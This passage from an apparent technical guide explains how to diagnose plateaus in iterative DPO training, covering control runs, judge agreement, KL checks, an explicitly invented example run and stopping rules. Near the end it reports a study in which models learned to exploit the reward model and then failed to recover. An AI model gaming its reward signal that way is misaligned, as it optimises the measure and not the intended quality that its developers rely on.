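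A positive control tests whether the training setup can learn something easy. The developer trains for a few dozen steps on pairs that the model should learn easily, such as an ordinary answer as the chosen response and the same answer with its sentences shuffled as the rejected one. Everything else should match the stalled round, including the learning-rate schedule and number format. If the margin on held-out control pairs doesn't grow, better preference data won't help. If it does grow, the code works, but the learning rate may still be too low for subtler differences. Running the same control with the settings from round one shows how fast the margin should grow.

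**Do the pairs still have weight, and are there enough of them?** Scoring the existing pairs requires no training. Xu and colleagues count a pair as active if its loss weight is above 1/e, or about 0.37. At β = 0.1, this excludes every pair with a margin above 5.4, even though a pair with a margin of 20 still has a weight of 0.12. Plotting all the weights avoids having to choose a cutoff. The plot should also show the share of prompts that yield a pair, because a round can have high weights but very few pairs.

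**Would another judge give the same labels?** The developer has a second judge label a few hundred fresh pairs without seeing the original labels. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a problem writer, a solver and a judge together, did this in every iteration with Claude Opus 4.8 as the outside judge. In one type of pair, the chosen response came from splitting a problem into subtasks. The outside judge preferred that response in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration, which is much worse than guessing. If the outside judge was right, most of those labels favored the worse response. Agreement stayed below half through the third iteration. The other type of pair was reliable from the start, so a single average over both would have hidden the problem.

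To check whether the model is still changing, the developer measures its KL divergence from the previous iterate and from the initial model, and compares both with the noise floor. This takes thousands of sampled responses. A divergence at the floor is a reason to recheck the weights and the learning rate. A larger divergence means the model has changed, though the change may not be useful.

**Could the evaluation have detected the expected gain?** The sample-size calculation can come first because it takes only a minute. Running a larger evaluation is often expensive, but an objective test can cost much less. Zhang and Fan scored 1,359 multiple-choice questions on a laptop graphics card in about three minutes per model. Their audit also checks for leaked questions and changes in answer format. In the chained runs, the total probability the models assigned to the four valid answer letters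 fell from 100% to between 85% and 91%, a change that an accuracy score alone wouldn't reveal.

### A control with random labels

Training moves the weights even when the labels carry no information. The scrambled-label copy described earlier trains from the same iterate with a random half of its labels swapped, so its KL divergence from that iterate measures how much movement noise alone produces.

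The copy's margin on held-out pairs should stay near zero. At β = 0.1, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a resting margin of 4 when 40% of labels are wrong and 0.4 when 49% are wrong. Their theorem covers only error rates below one half, but the margin shrinks toward zero as the rate approaches that limit.

Researchers have used such controls with other training methods. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) repeated its whole training procedure on shuffled labels. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) randomly reassigned its preference weights ten times in each of four combinations of model and dataset. The real preferences increased the margin more than any of the forty reassignments did. But compared with equal weighting, all forty reassignments lowered the probability of human-written responses at least as much as the real preferences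 did. Of these two measures, only the margin distinguished real preferences from random ones.

Ten control runs are too few for a test at the usual 5% level. If the real labels were no better than random, the run trained on them would still beat all ten controls one time in eleven. A single comparison at the 5% level needs 19 controls, which is practical if each run lasts only a few hundred updates.

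The control also helps avoid crediting the labels with a gain they didn't cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the gain from random rewards came from leaked test questions, the algorithm's limit on large updates or the model's existing ability.

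Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* how much runs with random rewards vary. They trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. In one run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A random-label control therefore has to start from the same iterate as the real run and use more than one seed. DPO may react less strongly to random labels than reinforcement learning does, but the same precautions take little extra work.

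### Causes that produce the same signals

The table assumes a reference model that the developer refreshes each round. No single signal in it can separate causes with the same letter.

| Cause | Prompts yielding a pair | Judge repeats its label | Average loss weight after one pass | KL from previous iterate | Positive control | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates lost to rounding | Normal | Usually | Near 0.5 | Near the floor | Fails or is slow | A |
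| Learning rate too low | Normal | Usually | Near 0.5 | Near the floor | Fails or is slow | A |
| Responses too similar | Normal or low | About half the time | Near 0.5 | Small | Passes | B |
| Judge close to guessing | Normal or low | About half the time | Near 0.5 | Small | Passes | B |
| Optimum of the signal reached | Normal or low | About half the time | Near 0.5 | Small | Passes | B |
| Prompts always or never solved | Low | Usually | Falls | Small | Passes | – |
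| Margins saturated early | Normal | Usually | Near zero | Clearly above the floor | Passes | – |
| Preferences that form a circle | Normal | Usually | Falls | Clearly above the floor | Passes | C |
| Judge rewards the wrong quality | Normal | Usually | Falls | Clearly above the floor | Passes | C |
| Evaluation too coarse | Normal | Usually | Falls | Clearly above the floor | Passes | C |

For group A, the developer can repeat the positive control with fp32 weights at the same learning rate. If the control now succeeds, rounding was the problem.

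The causes in Group B are harder to tell apart. When a judge shows no preference between two answers, the judge may be too weak or the answers may be equally good. A stronger judge or a panel of people can distinguish these cases. The gradient norms of individual pairs help identify near-identical responses.

In group C, the model is learning from its labels, so training on real labels should clearly beat training on random ones. Comparing the latest iterate with several older ones shows whether the model is cycling, and checking the judge against human labels shows whether its preferences differ from people's. The remaining test is a larger evaluation. Causes can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

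### Changing one thing at a time

Training experiments can directly test an explanation for the stall. Each should start from the same iterate and run alongside an unchanged round, because the unchanged round may also score higher by luck.

If new prompts restart progress, the old ones had probably run out of useful comparisons. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close to this test. It trained a coach with DPO on conversations with a simulated client. With a frozen client, the coach's score levelled off at around 3.1 out of 5 from round five. When the researchers also trained the client to be more difficult each round, the coach rose from 2.80 to 4.25 by round 12. Both coaches had the same base model, so its capacity can't explain the plateau. The paper's explanation is that the frozen client no longer drew out replies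 of clearly different quality. However, the test client came from the co-training run, so the co-trained coach had practised against similar clients, which may exaggerate the gap.

To test the judge, the developer should relabel the same pairs with a stronger one, so that only the labels change. If results improve, label quality was holding the run back. Qi's team saw such an improvement when they switched to exact labels for their logic puzzles. If the stronger judge makes no difference, the labels were probably good enough, or the samples contained nothing better to choose.

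Taking rejected responses from the initial model tests whether a run stalled because the chosen and rejected responses were too similar. A gain could come from the greater contrast or from more accurate labels, since such pairs are also easier to judge. Having a strong judge label both the old and new pairs removes most of that ambiguity. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a speech model trained on 200 human-labelled pairs per round reached its highest listener rating in round two. The researchers hypothesize that later pairs differed too little, which this test could help check.

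Returning the learning rate to its earlier peak and training on fresh preference pairs tests whether the updates had become too small. If learning resumes, the reason is still uncertain, because larger updates are also less likely to be lost to rounding. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* studies this kind of stall but leaves repeated rounds of training for future work.

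Because a larger evaluation doesn't change the model, any gain it reveals means the plateau was a measurement artifact. If no gain appears, the developer can call the plateau real only if the confidence interval excludes the smallest useful gain. The new evaluation should use new prompts, because adding prompts to an old test only after a disappointing result raises the risk of a false positive. Small tests can also rank models incorrectly. Verma describes a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

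### An invented run with a misleading plateau

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on math problems for four rounds of equal length, with an exact answer checker, a refreshed reference and β = 0.1. The test has 5,000 problems and can reliably detect a gain of about 1.5 points. The model starts at 60.0%.

| Measurement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
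| Test accuracy | 67.1% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Prompts yielding a pair | 71% | 66% | 61% | 57% |
| Final scaled margin | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Final average loss weight | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| KL from previous iterate (noise floor 0.02) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With each round, the model improves less, fewer prompts yield a pair, and the margin grows less. The obvious explanation is that the model is running out of useful pairs, so the developer considers buying new problems.

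A shortage of good math pairs doesn't explain the stall. The checker's labels are reliable, and 57% of the prompts still yield a pair. The loss weight is 0.45, which means the model has barely begun to fit the pairs it has. The positive control doesn't use the math pairs, yet it shows the same problem. On the same easy pairs, the scaled margin reaches 2.8 with the settings from round one but only 0.4 with those from round four.

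The cause was visible in the logged learning rate. Each round had resumed from the last checkpoint, and Hugging Face's trainer restores the state of the learning-rate schedule when it resumes, so a single linear decay ran across all four rounds. The average learning rate was 87.5% of its peak in round one, then 62.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, a ratio of 7:5:3:1. The accuracy gains were roughly proportional to these rates, at 7.1, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.8 points.

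To confirm this, the developer repeats round four from the third iterate, with three seeds for each version. The unchanged round averages 75.8%. With new problems, the average is 76.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from no improvement on this test. With the old problems and a restarted schedule, the average is 78.8%.

If the developer had instead bought the new problems and started a fresh run with them, the schedule would also have restarted and accuracy would have risen to about 79%. The developer would then have credited the new problems for the gain. The old problems may still run out a few rounds later, because the share that yields a pair is falling.

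### Setting a stopping rule in advance

A developer who decides when to stop after seeing the scores can easily mistake a lucky round for progress or an unlucky one for a plateau. *MAPRO* (2025), a method for improving prompts, stops when none of the last T rounds (for example, T = 3) raised the validation score by more than ε, a rule the developer can set beforehand.

This rule needs care when the scores are noisy. With ε = 0 and T = 3, it stops the run only if the score fails to rise for three consecutive rounds. If the four iterates being compared are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, this happens about 1 time in 24, so the run would usually continue long after it had stopped improving. With ε set to one point, the rule can stop a run that gains 0.9 points every round. Comparing the latest iterate directly with the one from three rounds earlier would detect the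 total gain of 2.7 points, provided the evaluation is large enough.

The threshold should also be larger than the noise. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* uses a 15-point threshold to stay above the variation between runs of its LLM judge. A developer can estimate that variation by training one round twice with different seeds.

Stopping after a single disappointing round is risky. Suppose every round brings a real gain, and the evaluation independently detects each gain 80% of the time. Over four rounds, the chance that at least one shows no gain is 59%. Requiring two such rounds in a row before stopping cuts the chance of a false stop to about 10%, but adds at least one extra round when the plateau is real. A reasonable plan is to run the quick checks after the first round with no detected gain, and to stop after a second in a row if the checks find no fault.

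A developer who stops training too early never sees the gains they missed. In the coaching experiment, the two versions of the coach differed by only about 0.06 points in the early rounds, but by 1.15 points in round 12. Someone who compared them early would have concluded that training the client was a waste.

Stopping too late can harm the model as well as waste computing time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of reinforcement learning in which they retrained the reward model each time. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds. Models that had learned to exploit the reward model early on often failed to recover when training continued from them. Restarting each round from the initial fine-tuned model was more robust but limited how far the model could improve. These experiments used a 410-million-parameter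 model and an algorithm other than DPO, so gains may fade at a different round in DPO.

Saving every iterate lets the developer go back to one from before the damage. But if the developer picks the iterate with the highest score, that score tends to overstate its quality. If ten iterates are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The developer can correct for this by scoring the selected iterate again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.
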